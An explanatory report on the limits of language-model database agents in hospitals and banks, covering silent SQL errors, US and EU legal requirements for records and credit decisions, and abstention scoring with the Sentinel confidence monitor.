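# Limits on Language-Model Database Agents in Medical and Financial Settings

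## What a database agent does and why its errors cost more in medicine and finance

A database agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, including computer code) that writes and runs database queries over several steps, then answers a question or acts on what it finds. It lets people who cannot write queries get data they would otherwise have to request from an analyst. *Inside OpenAI’s in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that OpenAI built for its own staff, who work with some 70,000 datasets. *From Benchmarks to Production* (Sehanobish, Coelho and colleagues, 2026) presents one that Kensho Technologies runs over company accounts and corporate deals. Hospitals could also use such agents, since doctors and researchers look up information in patient records all day.

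A hospital, bank or regulator has to decide which data the agent may read, whether it may change any of it, and how far people may rely on its answers. Those decisions depend on how the agent works and how it fails.

### Tables, schemas and queries

Hospitals and banks keep much of their data in relational databases, which store it in tables. *Concepts*, a page in the manual for the PostgreSQL database system, defines a table as a named collection of rows. Each row describes one thing, such as a loan or a hospital admission, and each column holds one fact about it, such as the balance or the date. A bank typically has one table for customers, another for loans and a third for income records, with a customer number in all three so that software can match the rows about the same customer.

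The schema describes those tables, their columns and the links between them. Two databases with the same kind of content can have different schemas. eICU and MIMIC-IV are both public collections of intensive-care records, but eICU stores a prescription as a single string, such as "clopidogrel bisulfate 75 mg po tabs", while MIMIC-IV puts the drug, the dose and the unit in separate columns. Financial schemas can be even harder to read. The databases behind Kensho's agent represent "annual" and "revenue" only as code numbers, whose meanings are stored in other tables.

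SQL is the standard language for querying and changing relational databases. A simple query looks like this:

```sql
SELECT balance
FROM loans
WHERE customer_id = 417;
```

The query takes the balance column from the loans table and keeps only the rows for customer 417. A query combines tables with a join, which pairs rows from two tables whose values match in a chosen column.

### One request from question to answer

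A doctor might ask a hospital's agent how many patients received Lopressor, a brand of blood-pressure drug. The agent's language model only produces text. A surrounding program sends any query in that text to the database and adds the result to what the model reads next. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (Song, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent whose model can, at each turn, write an exploratory query, write a final query whose result becomes the answer, or declare that the database cannot answer the question.

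The doctor's question is incomplete because it gives no time period. Lee, Chay and colleagues (*From Conversation to Query Execution*, 2025) read the query logs of a large academic medical centre, then built a test for hospital agents around vague opening questions like this one. A good agent asks which period the doctor means. It then searches the schema for a table of prescriptions, writes a query that counts the patients with "Lopressor" in the drug column, and runs it.

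The database returns zero. Zero is a valid count, and an agent that stopped here would tell the doctor that nobody had taken the drug. But the hospital may have recorded it under its generic name, metoprolol tartrate. The agents that Lee and colleagues tested can search stored values as well as table and column names, and can look up medical terms on the web. An agent with those tools can find the generic name, rewrite the query, run it again and report the new count. It should also mention the substitution, since the doctor may have wanted only the brand.

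An agent revises its work only when something prompts it to. Song and colleagues tell their model that an empty result may mean the query is faulty, and OpenAI's agent rechecks its work when an intermediate result looks wrong, such as when it has no rows. Kensho's agent retries only if the database reports an error, and only once, to keep waiting times short. A wrong number that looks ordinary would not prompt any of these agents to revise its work.

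The agent described so far only reads data, but SQL also has commands that add, alter and delete rows. An agent with permission to use them could correct a dose, mark a loan as repaid or close an account. A wrong change can mislead more people than a wrong answer because it enters the record, where other people's correct queries will retrieve it. Song and colleagues instruct their model not to modify data, but an instruction doesn't prevent it from doing so. If the agent connects through a read-only database account, the database will refuse the change whatever the model writes.

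An agent that only reads a database can still indirectly change something, for example when another program uses its answer to set a credit limit.

### A wrong answer without an error message

A silent error is a query that runs without an error message and returns a plausible but wrong result. Take a customer with two loans, of 10,000 and 5,000, and two income records, 3,000 for March and 3,400 for April. A loan officer asks for the customer's total debt and average monthly income. The agent writes:

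```sql
SELECT SUM(l.balance)        AS total_debt,
       AVG(i.monthly_income) AS average_income
FROM loans AS l
JOIN income_records AS i
  ON i.customer_id = l.customer_id
WHERE l.customer_id = 417;
```

The join matches on the customer number alone, so it pairs every loan with every income record. Before it adds anything up, the database has four rows:

| Loan balance | Monthly income |
|---|---|
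| 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 3,400 |
| 5,000 | 3,000 |
| 5,000 | 3,400 |

The sum of the first column is 30,000. The customer owes 15,000.

The database returns no error message because the query is valid. The tables and columns exist, the account has permission to read them, and the column contains numbers that can be added. The database has no record of what the loan officer wanted to know, so it cannot check the result against that.

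This error is hard to notice. The average income is still correct, at 3,200, because the join repeats each income record the same number of times. An officer who checks that figure against a payslip will find that they match, and may then trust the debt figure more. The size of the error also depends on how many income records the customer has. The query would return a debt of 45,000 for a customer with three income records, but the correct 15,000 for a customer with one. A bank that tested the query on a few customers with one income record each would see nothing wrong.

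The repair is to add up the loans before bringing in anything else:

```sql
SELECT
  (SELECT SUM(balance) FROM loans
   WHERE customer_id = 417) AS total_debt,
  (SELECT AVG(monthly_income) FROM income_records
   WHERE customer_id = 417) AS average_income;
```

People have long made this mistake too. Aalto University's database course page *Summaries Across Related Tables* warns students about it with a query that counts eight flashcards in a deck of four. The course recommends computing the number a second way and comparing the results, which would have exposed the 30,000 immediately. Xu and colleagues list joins in which many rows match many others among the common faults that "can silently invalidate results".

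In medicine, the equivalent error can be a single condition missing from a query. Song and colleagues show an agent that is asked about a patient's current hospital stay but pools all the patient's past admissions and states the wrong value as fact. For example, if the question is about the lowest haemoglobin level during this stay, a query that selects the patient but omits the admission number may return a reading from an operation three years ago. The reading is genuine and belongs to the right patient, so it looks like any other result. Song and colleagues point out that clinicians can seldom inspect the SQL behind an answer and tend to accept confident output from a machine.

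Queries like these account for a large share of the errors. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026), which covers a system for Oracle databases, classifies 174 queries that ran but returned the wrong result, and attributes an estimated 60 to 70% of them to totals taken at the wrong level, as in the loan example. In *AskWise* (2026), 177 of one model's queries ran but did not match the expected result, while six failed to run. That comparison somewhat overstates the problem. Of 100 mismatches sampled from two models, 46 involved a difference in the output columns, and in one of these the query had only returned two figures in a different order from the answer key. The financial evidence is stronger. When Sehanobish and colleagues tested seven existing systems on Kensho's data, over 99% of the queries ran, but no system answered more than half of the questions correctly.

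### Why the same mistake costs more in a patient record or a loan file

If a query joins a film's awards to its cast in the same careless way, a film with three awards and ten actors appears to have won thirty awards. A user who misses the error loses little. An error in a sales dashboard matters more, but the company that relies on the wrong figure also chose the tool and bears the loss. Anthropic (2026) has its model Claude handle 95% of its internal business analytics queries, with about 95% accuracy overall. The company admits that it has no robust solution for wrong answers that look plausible and go unchallenged. It requires a person to approve anything sent to its leadership and accepts the risk of error in the rest, which seems reasonable for routine business questions.

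When a loan officer relies on the 30,000 figure, the applicant, not the officer, goes without the loan. Whether a bank or hospital can accept a trade-off like Anthropic's depends on three requirements: error tolerance, access control and auditability.

Error tolerance is how many wrong answers, and of which kinds, an organisation will accept, given the harm each causes and who bears it. It can be high for a film database. Two incidents involving patients and borrowers show how far the effects of an undetected error can spread. Neither involved a language model, so they show what can happen after an error but not how often agents make one.

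The first began in SystmOne, a records system that many English general practices use. Its supplier, TPP, had built in the QRISK2 calculator, which estimates a patient's ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke. In April 2016, TPP found that the software had been mistranslating codes from the medical record when it filled in the calculator. Pulse's *In full*, which reproduces NHS England's letter to the practices, dates the possibly inaccurate scores to 2009. Scores were unaffected when doctors entered the data by hand. The fault was in the automatic step from record to result, which a database agent takes over.

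TPP estimated that 260,000 to 270,000 patients were affected, according to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected*. The British medicines regulator, MHRA (2016), judged the overall risk to them low. Most scores had changed only slightly, and the danger was to patients whose corrected score crossed the threshold for treatment. If one of these patients was already taking statins and the new score fell below 10%, the doctor could not tell what the score would have been without the drug, because the drug had lowered the cholesterol reading used in the calculation.

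The other incident happened at Equifax, one of the largest American credit reporting agencies. CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025), from the US consumer finance regulator, describes a code change in March 2022 that made some scoring models count from a fixed date instead of the current one. Over three weeks, the change left more than 600,000 people with scores at least 10 points too low, and thousands may have received worse credit terms. A separate fault that month duplicated debts in collection in 46,400 files. Equifax corrected the code in April but was still removing duplicates in November. The people affected could not have prevented either error. Equifax agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings. CFPB's *Equifax, Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* (2025) explains that the $15 million penalty also covered other failures, mainly in how Equifax handled disputes.

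Access control is the set of limits on which records the agent may read or change, and on whose behalf, enforced by something other than the model. A film database hardly needs it. A sales dashboard holds commercial secrets, but they belong to the company, which can usually protect them by deciding which tables each employee may open. OpenAI's agent works this way, inheriting the permissions of whoever is asking. Kensho's agent checks before running a query that it touches only approved tables. Checking only the table would be too coarse for a hospital, where a nurse may need the table of test results every hour but have no legitimate reason to look up a neighbour in it. The hospital owes that neighbour confidentiality, in most places by law. If the agent gives the nurse the neighbour's results, it breaches that confidentiality even though the answer is correct, and the disclosure can't be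 undone.

Auditability means that someone other than the user can later establish who asked what, which query ran, what data it returned and what decision followed. Nobody will demand this of a film database, and a sales figure can often be checked by running the query again. But a refused borrower may contest the decision months later, when the balances have changed and the same query gives a different number. Such challenges are routine, and Equifax alone processes about 765,000 disputes a month. The doctors who reviewed the heart-risk scores had the same problem, because the new scores used current data and a rise could reflect either the old fault or the patient having aged.

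OpenAI's agent summarises its assumptions and steps beside each answer and links to the underlying results. This helps the employee who asked the question and knows what to check. The borrower never saw the screen, so they can challenge the 30,000 figure only if the bank has kept the query that produced it.

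## What the law requires of access to medical and financial records

American and European laws determine who may read patient and credit records, what database operators must log, and what lenders must do for applicants they turn down. Most of these rules are older than language models, but they apply to database agents because they cover any software that handles the data. The European Union has also written rules specifically for AI, but has postponed the most relevant ones until at least December 2027.

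### Patient records in the United States

The main federal law on patient records is HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996. It binds health insurers, most hospitals and doctors, and their "business associates", the outside firms that handle identifiable health data for them. A company that runs a hospital's agent, or the language model behind it, is normally a business associate, and the hospital needs a contract with the company before any patient data reaches the company's servers. *Minimum Necessary*, from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces HIPAA, explains that such a contract cannot authorise a use of data that would break the privacy rules if the hospital did it itself.

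HIPAA's Security Rule requires a hospital to limit access to "those persons or software programs" to which it has granted access rights (*§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*, in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, as of July 2026). The agent therefore needs access rights of its own, and the hospital has to decide what they are, much as it would for a new employee.

The same section requires a unique name or number for each user, so that the hospital can track who did what. An agent that sends every query through one shared database account makes this difficult, because the database logs the agent and not the nurse who asked. The hospital must also "record and examine" activity in its systems, so it has to review its logs as well as collect them. The rule does not specify what a log entry must contain. Another standard requires the hospital to protect records from improper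 alteration or destruction, which matters if the agent may write to the database.

These requirements are all in force, but some are flexible. Encryption of stored records and automatic logoff are "addressable", so a hospital may use an alternative, or in some cases do without, if it documents why the measure would not be reasonable. In January 2025 HHS proposed to make nearly all such measures mandatory and to require a written inventory of the technology that handles patient data. A database agent would belong in that inventory.

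HHS has not adopted the proposal, so a hospital that installs an agent now has to meet the existing rule. *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reports that the department moved the expected date of the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified it as a long-term action. The firm suspects that only the less controversial parts will survive. In November, in *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026), the EHR Association, a trade group for makers of record systems, still treated July 2027 as the earliest date for the final rule. It also objected that the draft requires encryption to "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any.

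The Privacy Rule, also part of HIPAA, governs how much data people may use. Section 164.502(b), reproduced in J. J. Keller's *§ 164.502 Uses and disclosures of protected health information*, requires a hospital to make reasonable efforts to limit health information to the minimum necessary for the purpose. The exception for treatment covers only disclosures to a health care provider and requests by one. HHS explains in its answers to common questions that the minimum-necessary standard still applies when a hospital's own staff use records for treatment.

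Hospitals have a lot of freedom to decide what their clinicians need. HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement* says that a hospital's policies must identify which classes of staff need access, to which kinds of data and under what conditions. A policy may open the entire medical record to doctors and nurses involved in treatment if it says so explicitly and gives a justification. Nobody has to review each use. A hospital whose policies already give a patient's doctor access to the entire record can therefore let an agent retrieve anything in it for that doctor.

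The rule restricts other uses more tightly. For instance, an agent does not need names to count the patients who received Lopressor. It could fetch a list of patients and count them itself, but that would expose their identities unnecessarily, since the database could do the counting and return only the total.

If an outside company hosts the language model, every query result that the agent passes to the model leaves the hospital. The company is not a health care provider, so by the rule's wording the treatment exception does not cover that transfer, even when a treating doctor asked the question. The hospital should be able to explain why the model needed each kind of data it received, including exploratory query results that never appeared in the answer.

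A hospital can use standard protocols for routine requests from outside, but HHS requires it to review each non-routine disclosure individually when the minimum-necessary rule applies. An agent might prepare the response to an unusual request from an insurer, but the hospital could not let it send the data under a blanket permission.

New amendments to the Privacy Rule, not yet in force as of December 2026, will add to these duties. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) reports that they halve the time for answering a patient's request for their own records, from 30 calendar days to 15, with one possible extension of 30 days. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a notice from the congressional watchdog, gives their publication date as November 19, 2026 and their effective date as January 19, 2027. Hospitals then have 180 days to comply, until mid-July 2027. A hospital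 might want to use an agent to gather a patient's records faster, but an incomplete search could deprive the patient of part of the file.

The original proposal also contained an exception to the minimum-necessary rule. According to NCVHS (2026), a committee that advises HHS on health data, the exception would cover disclosures to health plans for coordinating an individual patient's care, but not for work on whole populations. A hospital whose agent will answer insurers should check the final wording before relying on the exception.

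These amendments also show that an agency's published plans don't reliably predict what it will do. In July, Davis Wright Tremaine expected HHS to leave out the shorter deadline because the department had listed a separate proposal on the subject, but HHS included the deadline four months later. The July 2027 date for the Security Rule is similarly uncertain.

### Credit decisions in the United States

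A lender may obtain a person's credit report only for a purpose that the Fair Credit Reporting Act permits, such as deciding on a loan the person has applied for. An agent with standing access to credit reports needs a way to link each retrieval to a permitted purpose.

Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, applies to a lender's decision whether or not the lender uses AI. Under section 1002.9, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of their right to request those reasons. It can't simply cite its internal policies or say the applicant's score was too low.

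The official commentary on the rule requires the stated reasons to match the factors the lender actually considered. Those reasons must come from what the loan officer reviewed or, if a scoring system made the decision, from the factors it scored. A bank that uses a database agent therefore has to know which of the agent's figures went into the decision, and it cannot ask a language model to compose a plausible explanation afterwards.

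This duty might not expose a silent error. Suppose the officer in the earlier example refuses the loan because the agent reported a debt of 30,000 when the customer owed 15,000. The bank could write "excessive obligations in relation to income", a reason listed on the regulation's sample form. That reason is specific and truthfully describes what the officer considered, but it omits the figure, so the applicant may never learn that the figure was wrong.

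A credit report might not help either. When a report contributed to the refusal, the applicant can get a free copy and dispute mistakes in it. But the agent doubled the debt while querying the bank's own tables, so the report itself could be accurate.

Section 1002.12 of Regulation B requires lenders to keep the information they used to evaluate a consumer's credit application for 25 months after they notify the applicant of the decision. A database agent's written answer seems to be covered if the loan officer relied on it. It is less clear whether the lender must also keep the SQL query that produced the answer.

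Bank supervisors also used to expect banks to follow SR 11-7, their 2011 model risk guidance on testing and governing quantitative models, when using software to inform such decisions. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, announced on April 17 that the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had replaced that guidance. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the other documents the agencies withdrew at the same time, including the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models.

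The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. Both parts of a database agent's work appear to be excluded, because the language model that writes the query is generative and the query itself may only add up balances.

Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* confirms that the guidance still covers AI that is neither generative nor agentic, which can include a conventional credit-scoring model. A bank could therefore carefully validate its scoring model on clean historical data, then feed it a doubled debt figure from an agent that the guidance does not address.

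The guidance is not binding, even for the models it covers. The OCC says it will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, which it expects to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors can still act against violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices. The agencies planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that, for now, bankers must work out for themselves how to treat agents.

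### Health data and automated decisions in the European Union

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies. One exception permits processing for diagnosis and care under the responsibility of someone bound by professional secrecy. A hospital can use an agent on this basis, but it must still restrict access to people who need the data for a permitted purpose.

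Article 9 can also affect a bank. In a 2022 case about officials' published declarations of interests, the EU's Court of Justice held that data can be sensitive even when they reveal a protected fact only indirectly. The declarations named officials' partners, so a reader could infer the officials' sexual orientation. Regular payments to a cancer clinic could similarly suggest an illness. An agent that searches a loan applicant's transactions for spending patterns might show such payments to a loan officer even though nobody asked about health. Lawyers disagree about how far this reasoning extends to ordinary payment records. A bank can avoid much of the problem by giving the agent the totals it needs instead of every transaction.

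Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, where a law authorises it, or where the person has explicitly consented. For the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter when the decision uses health data.

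The Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment of December 7, 2023 made it harder for a bank to avoid Article 22 by having an employee make the final decision. SCHUFA is Germany's largest credit bureau. A woman whose loan application had failed asked it how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and explained its general method, but withheld the weights given to different factors as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

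The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the result when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal in almost every instance. The Court of Justice was concerned that if only the lender's final step counted, the applicant could not get an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender would usually not have one to give. It also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person invokes it.

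A second ruling, in February 2025, clarified what such an explanation must contain. An Austrian customer had been unable to get a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how her data had been used and what the result was. A copy of the algorithm would not be enough. If a company claims a trade secret, a regulator or court must weigh that interest against the person's right. A bank therefore needs to know which records its agent used, and how they affected the outcome, before a customer asks.

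### The AI Act's postponed duties

Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk uses of AI include assessing people's creditworthiness or scoring their credit, except to detect fraud, and assessing risk or setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. A database agent could fall into either category if its supplier intends it for that work.

High-risk systems must automatically log events throughout their working life. The organisation that uses one must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law requires something different. Banks keep them as part of the records that financial law already requires. Six months may be too short for a loan dispute, so a bank should aim to keep its logs longer.

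The Act also requires human oversight by people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. For a database agent, the overseer would need to be able to find out how it reached a total, because someone who sees only the finished number would have little basis for overriding it.

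None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed their August 2026 start. *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the amendment took effect on July 27 and moved the dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists by purpose, including credit scoring and insurance pricing, and the later one to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. The GDPR still applies, so the delay does not suspend the SCHUFA ruling.

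### A laboratory value for a treating doctor

Suppose a doctor asks for a patient's latest potassium level, and the agent shows the result with its date and unit. In the United States, the hospital must have given both the doctor and the agent access, and must be able to trace the query to the doctor. In the EU, the health-care exception in Article 9 of the GDPR can cover the retrieval. Article 22 is unlikely to apply because the agent has not decided anything about the patient.

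A database agent would face a separate set of safety rules if it became a medical device. Under the American 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that stores, transfers or displays laboratory results is not a device unless its maker intends it to interpret or analyse them. An agent that displays a potassium level has begun to interpret it if it also calls the level dangerous.

The Act also exempts some software that gives recommendations to doctors, but only if the doctor can independently review the basis for them. This condition is hard to apply to database agents. A doctor can look at a potassium value and judge whether a recommended treatment follows from it, but may be unable to tell whether the query selected the right hospital stay. Song and colleagues' agent selected the wrong one. One could argue that the doctor must be able to check the selection too. One could also argue that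 finding the value is only retrieval, and that the law requires a reviewable medical basis, not readable SQL. A link from each value to the original laboratory report would help under either reading.

European law makes a similar distinction. In a 2017 case about prescribing software, the Court of Justice held that a program is a medical device if it checks a patient's data for drug interactions and excessive doses, but not if it only stores or transmits data. EU guidance also excludes simple search. Lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether an agent that condenses ten years of results into a paragraph is a device, since choosing what to leave out involves some medical judgement. If it is, the AI Act's high-risk duties could apply to it from August 2028.

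None of these boundaries depends on accuracy. An agent that returns a haemoglobin level from the wrong admission is still only retrieving data, and may be subject to fewer rules than one that gives sound advice. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a lightly regulated agent makes only harmless errors.

### A file for a loan decision

A bank could ask an agent for anything from a list of account balances to a final decision. The legal position changes as the agent does more of the work:

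| What the agent delivers | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Stored balances and income records | The bank needs a permitted purpose for any credit report and must keep what it uses | Article 22 is unlikely to apply; the AI Act's exemption for preparatory work is plausible |
| Total debt and its ratio to income | The figure may become a principal reason for refusal | Lawyers disagree about both Article 22 and the AI Act |
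| A risk rating or advice to refuse | The bank must be able to identify the specific factors behind the rating | Article 22 applies if the bank draws strongly on the rating; high-risk under the AI Act from December 2027 |
| A refusal with no human review | Regulation B permits it, with specific reasons | Article 22 permits it only under an exception; high-risk under the AI Act from December 2027 |

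The second row is the most difficult because adding up debts can settle a bank's decision, even though it looks like clerical work. If a bank refuses anyone whose debt exceeds half their yearly income, the officer has nothing left to decide once the agent gives its total. The customer in the example earns 3,200 a month, or 38,400 a year. The true debt of 15,000 is 39% of that, which is within the limit, but the agent's figure of 30,000 is 78%, so the bank would refuse the customer.

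On a narrow reading of the SCHUFA judgment, this is still not an automated decision by the agent. The Court was asked about the predicted probability that someone will repay, and a sum of existing debts is not a prediction. The gap that worried the Court is also smaller when a bank runs its own agent, because the applicant can direct all their questions to one company. SCHUFA itself said after the judgment that most of its customers do not treat the score as decisive on its own.

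The broader reading depends on how people use the output. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued after the ruling that it also affects other AI systems whose results people tend to follow, and that a human reviewer needs the expertise and time to question those results. European data protection authorities had already said that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. On this view, an officer who approves whatever follows from the agent's ratio is not making the decision.

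The EU AI Act exempts a system from the high-risk category if it only performs a preparatory task and does not materially influence the outcome. The Act's preamble gives searching, indexing and linking files as examples, which describes much of what a database agent does. But the exemption is unavailable if the system profiles people, which means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as their economic situation. Some lawyers would say that calculating a debt-to-income ratio is profiling, while others would call it arithmetic on facts already in the file and say that whoever applies the bank's limit makes the evaluation.

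It seems safer for a bank to plan around the broader reading, at least where a fixed rule turns the agent's figure into an outcome. The bank can test how much its officers decide by counting how often they depart from what the figure implies. A low rate doesn't prove that they merely follow the figure, since they may agree with it because the files are usually right. Giving them some files with known errors would be a better test. If the officers approve those too, the bank will have trouble arguing that a person made the decision.

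## Deciding how many wrong answers are tolerable

None of these laws sets a permitted error rate for database agents, so a hospital or bank has to choose its own. Wrong answers and refusals to answer can both cause harm, so the organisation needs to decide how many useful answers it would give up to avoid one wrong answer. It can then use that number to work out when the agent should answer and when it should abstain.

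### A score that rewards refusal

If a test counts only correct answers, an agent loses nothing by guessing, because a wrong answer and a refusal both earn zero. Lee, Chay and colleagues (2024), in *TrustSQL*, proposed a different measure, the Reliability Score, together with a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with known answers) in which half the questions have no answer in the database. Each response earns or loses points as follows:

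| Question | Response | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Correct answer | +1 |
| Answerable | Refusal | 0 |
| Answerable | Wrong answer | −λ |
| Unanswerable | Refusal | +1 |
| Unanswerable | Any answer | −λ |

The test score is the average over all questions, so a perfect system scores 1. The penalty weight λ (lambda) is the number of correct answers that one delivered error cancels. Lee and colleagues define it as the ratio of the harm an error does to the good a correct answer does. If a correct answer saves a loan officer 20 minutes and a wrong one takes three hours to fix, λ is 9. This calculation counts only staff time, so the bank also has to decide how much weight to give harm to the applicant.

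*Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition on hospital records that used the score as its official measure. The organisers adapted questions that more than 200 staff at a South Korean university hospital had said they would ask to fit the records of 100 patients in MIMIC-IV. They set λ at 10. Of the 1,167 test questions, 233 were unanswerable, so a program that refused everything would have scored 0.20.

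Of the eight teams that finished, the winner scored 0.81 and the last team −7.13. Comparing each team's scores with and without the penalty shows that the winner delivered 8 errors and the last team 849. The runner-up, with 9 errors, put each question to three language models and answered only if all three agreed. The organisers caution that one effective technique, further training on the test questions, might not work in live use, where nobody has the questions in advance.

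A system that refuses every question earns a score equal to the share of unanswerable questions. That share was 20% in the competition and 50% in TrustSQL, so scores from the two tests are not directly comparable. Lee and colleagues treat any score above zero as good enough for deployment, which seems too generous because a system that never answers would pass. Beating the refuse-everything score is a better minimum. On TrustSQL's hospital questions, with λ at 10, none of the 14 methods they compared beat that score, and the best reached 0.47. Those methods relied on older models such as GPT-3.5.

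Even a score above that minimum can come from a nearly useless system. On another part of TrustSQL, the winning method answered one question correctly and refused the rest. An organisation should therefore read the score together with coverage, the share of questions the system answers.

### When to withhold an answer

Suppose the agent has produced an answer that is right with probability *p*. Delivering it earns 1 point with probability *p* and loses λ points with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected score is

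*p* − λ(1 − *p*).

Withholding it earns 0 if the question is answerable. Delivering is therefore at least as good whenever *p* − λ(1 − *p*) ≥ 0, which rearranges to

*p* ≥ λ / (1 + λ).

This is Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who studied when a character-recognition system should decline to classify an input. The rule is slightly too lenient here, because withholding earns a point if the question is unanswerable. If the probability of that is ε, the exact threshold is (λ + ε) / (1 + λ). With λ = 9 and ε = 5%, the threshold rises from 90% to 90.5%.

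An agent that is right on 95% of 1,000 answerable questions gives 950 correct answers and 50 wrong ones if it answers them all. With λ = 9, it scores 950 − 450 = 500 points. If it instead withholds the 200 answers it is least sure of, and 40 of those are wrong, it gives 790 correct answers and 10 wrong ones. Its score rises to 790 − 90 = 700 points, but its users lose 160 correct answers.

The comparison changes with λ:

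| λ | Threshold under Chow's rule | Points for answering everything | Points for withholding the 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 900 | 780 |
| 4 | 80% | 750 | 750 |
| 9 | 90% | 500 | 700 |
| 99 | 99% | −4,000 | −200 |

Of the withheld answers, 80% were right. That is above the threshold for λ = 1, so withholding them lowers the score, and below the threshold for λ = 9, so withholding them raises it. At λ = 4 the two policies score the same. At λ = 99 the agent should refuse all 1,000 questions and score zero, unless it can pick out a group of answers that are right more than 99% of the time.

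The gain depends entirely on which answers the agent withholds. If it withheld 200 at random, it would lose 190 correct answers to avoid 10 errors, and its score at λ = 9 would fall from 500 to 400.

The same formula converts an accuracy figure into a value of λ. An agent that answers everything with 95% accuracy breaks even at λ = 19. Anthropic accepts about that accuracy for routine business questions, which implies that one wrong figure does less harm than 19 correct ones do good. Few people can readily name a λ for patient records, but a doctor may be able to say how sure an agent should be before showing an answer. If the doctor says 98%, λ is 49.

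### Sentinel, a monitor for hospital queries

Chow's rule requires a probability for each answer, and a language model's stated confidence is a poor estimate of it. In October 2026, Song and colleagues published Sentinel, a separate program that estimates this probability from a transcript of the agent's reasoning, its queries and the database's results.

They used questions from EHRSQL, the hospital benchmark the competition was based on, and ran them on MIMIC-III, an older collection of intensive-care records. They trained Sentinel on 6,179 questions, adjusted it on another 2,160 and tested it once on 2,101 more. The three groups shared no question templates. Only 60 of the test questions were unanswerable, so refusing every question would have scored 0.03.

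Sentinel contains two small text classifiers. The first estimates whether the database can answer the question. It runs before the agent starts and after each step, and Sentinel stops the agent if the estimate falls too low. The second estimates whether the agent's answer is correct, and Sentinel applies Chow's rule to that estimate just before delivery. An optional mode also halts runs that look likely to fail. For GPT-4o at λ = 1, this mode cut the agent's steps by 13% without lowering the score.

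The table gives the Reliability Score of each of the five agents, first alone and then with Sentinel:

| Agent's model | Accuracy of delivered answers, alone | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 4 | Score at λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54% | 0.08 → 0.24 | −1.08 → 0.02 | −3.02 → 0.03 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.02 → 0.21 | −1.34 → 0.08 | −3.53 → 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31% | −0.23 → 0.06 | −1.61 → 0.03 | −3.91 → 0.03 |
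| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 22% | −0.46 → 0.10 | −2.43 → 0.03 | −5.72 → 0.03 |
| Phi-4-mini | 9% | −0.46 → 0.04 | −2.03 → 0.03 | −4.64 → 0.03 |

At λ = 1, Sentinel cut GPT-4o's coverage from 84% to 55% and raised its accuracy on delivered answers to 69%. GPT-4o-mini started at 84% coverage and 48% accuracy. With Sentinel, it had 38% coverage and 73% accuracy at λ = 1, 17% coverage and 86% accuracy at λ = 4, and 3% coverage and 95% accuracy at λ = 9.

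At λ = 1, four of the five agents clearly beat the policy of refusing everything, while Llama's small gain could be due to chance. At λ = 4 and λ = 9, no agent beat that policy by more than chance could explain. Sentinel correctly withheld nearly everything, which avoided the large losses the agents incurred on their own but left the hospital with almost no answers.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results demonstrate the method but reveal little about the accuracy of a current agent. A better agent would give Sentinel more answers worth delivering, but its errors might also be harder to spot. Song and colleagues measured how often the correctness classifier ranked a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. The classifier scored 92% for Qwen and Phi, the two least accurate agents, whose failed runs were full of database errors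 and hasty inventions. It scored only 76% for GPT-4o, whose failed runs looked like its successful ones. Ability alone doesn't explain the difference, since the classifier scored even lower, 71%, on Llama's long, wandering runs. But the researchers warn that the signal may weaken as agents' failures become less obvious.

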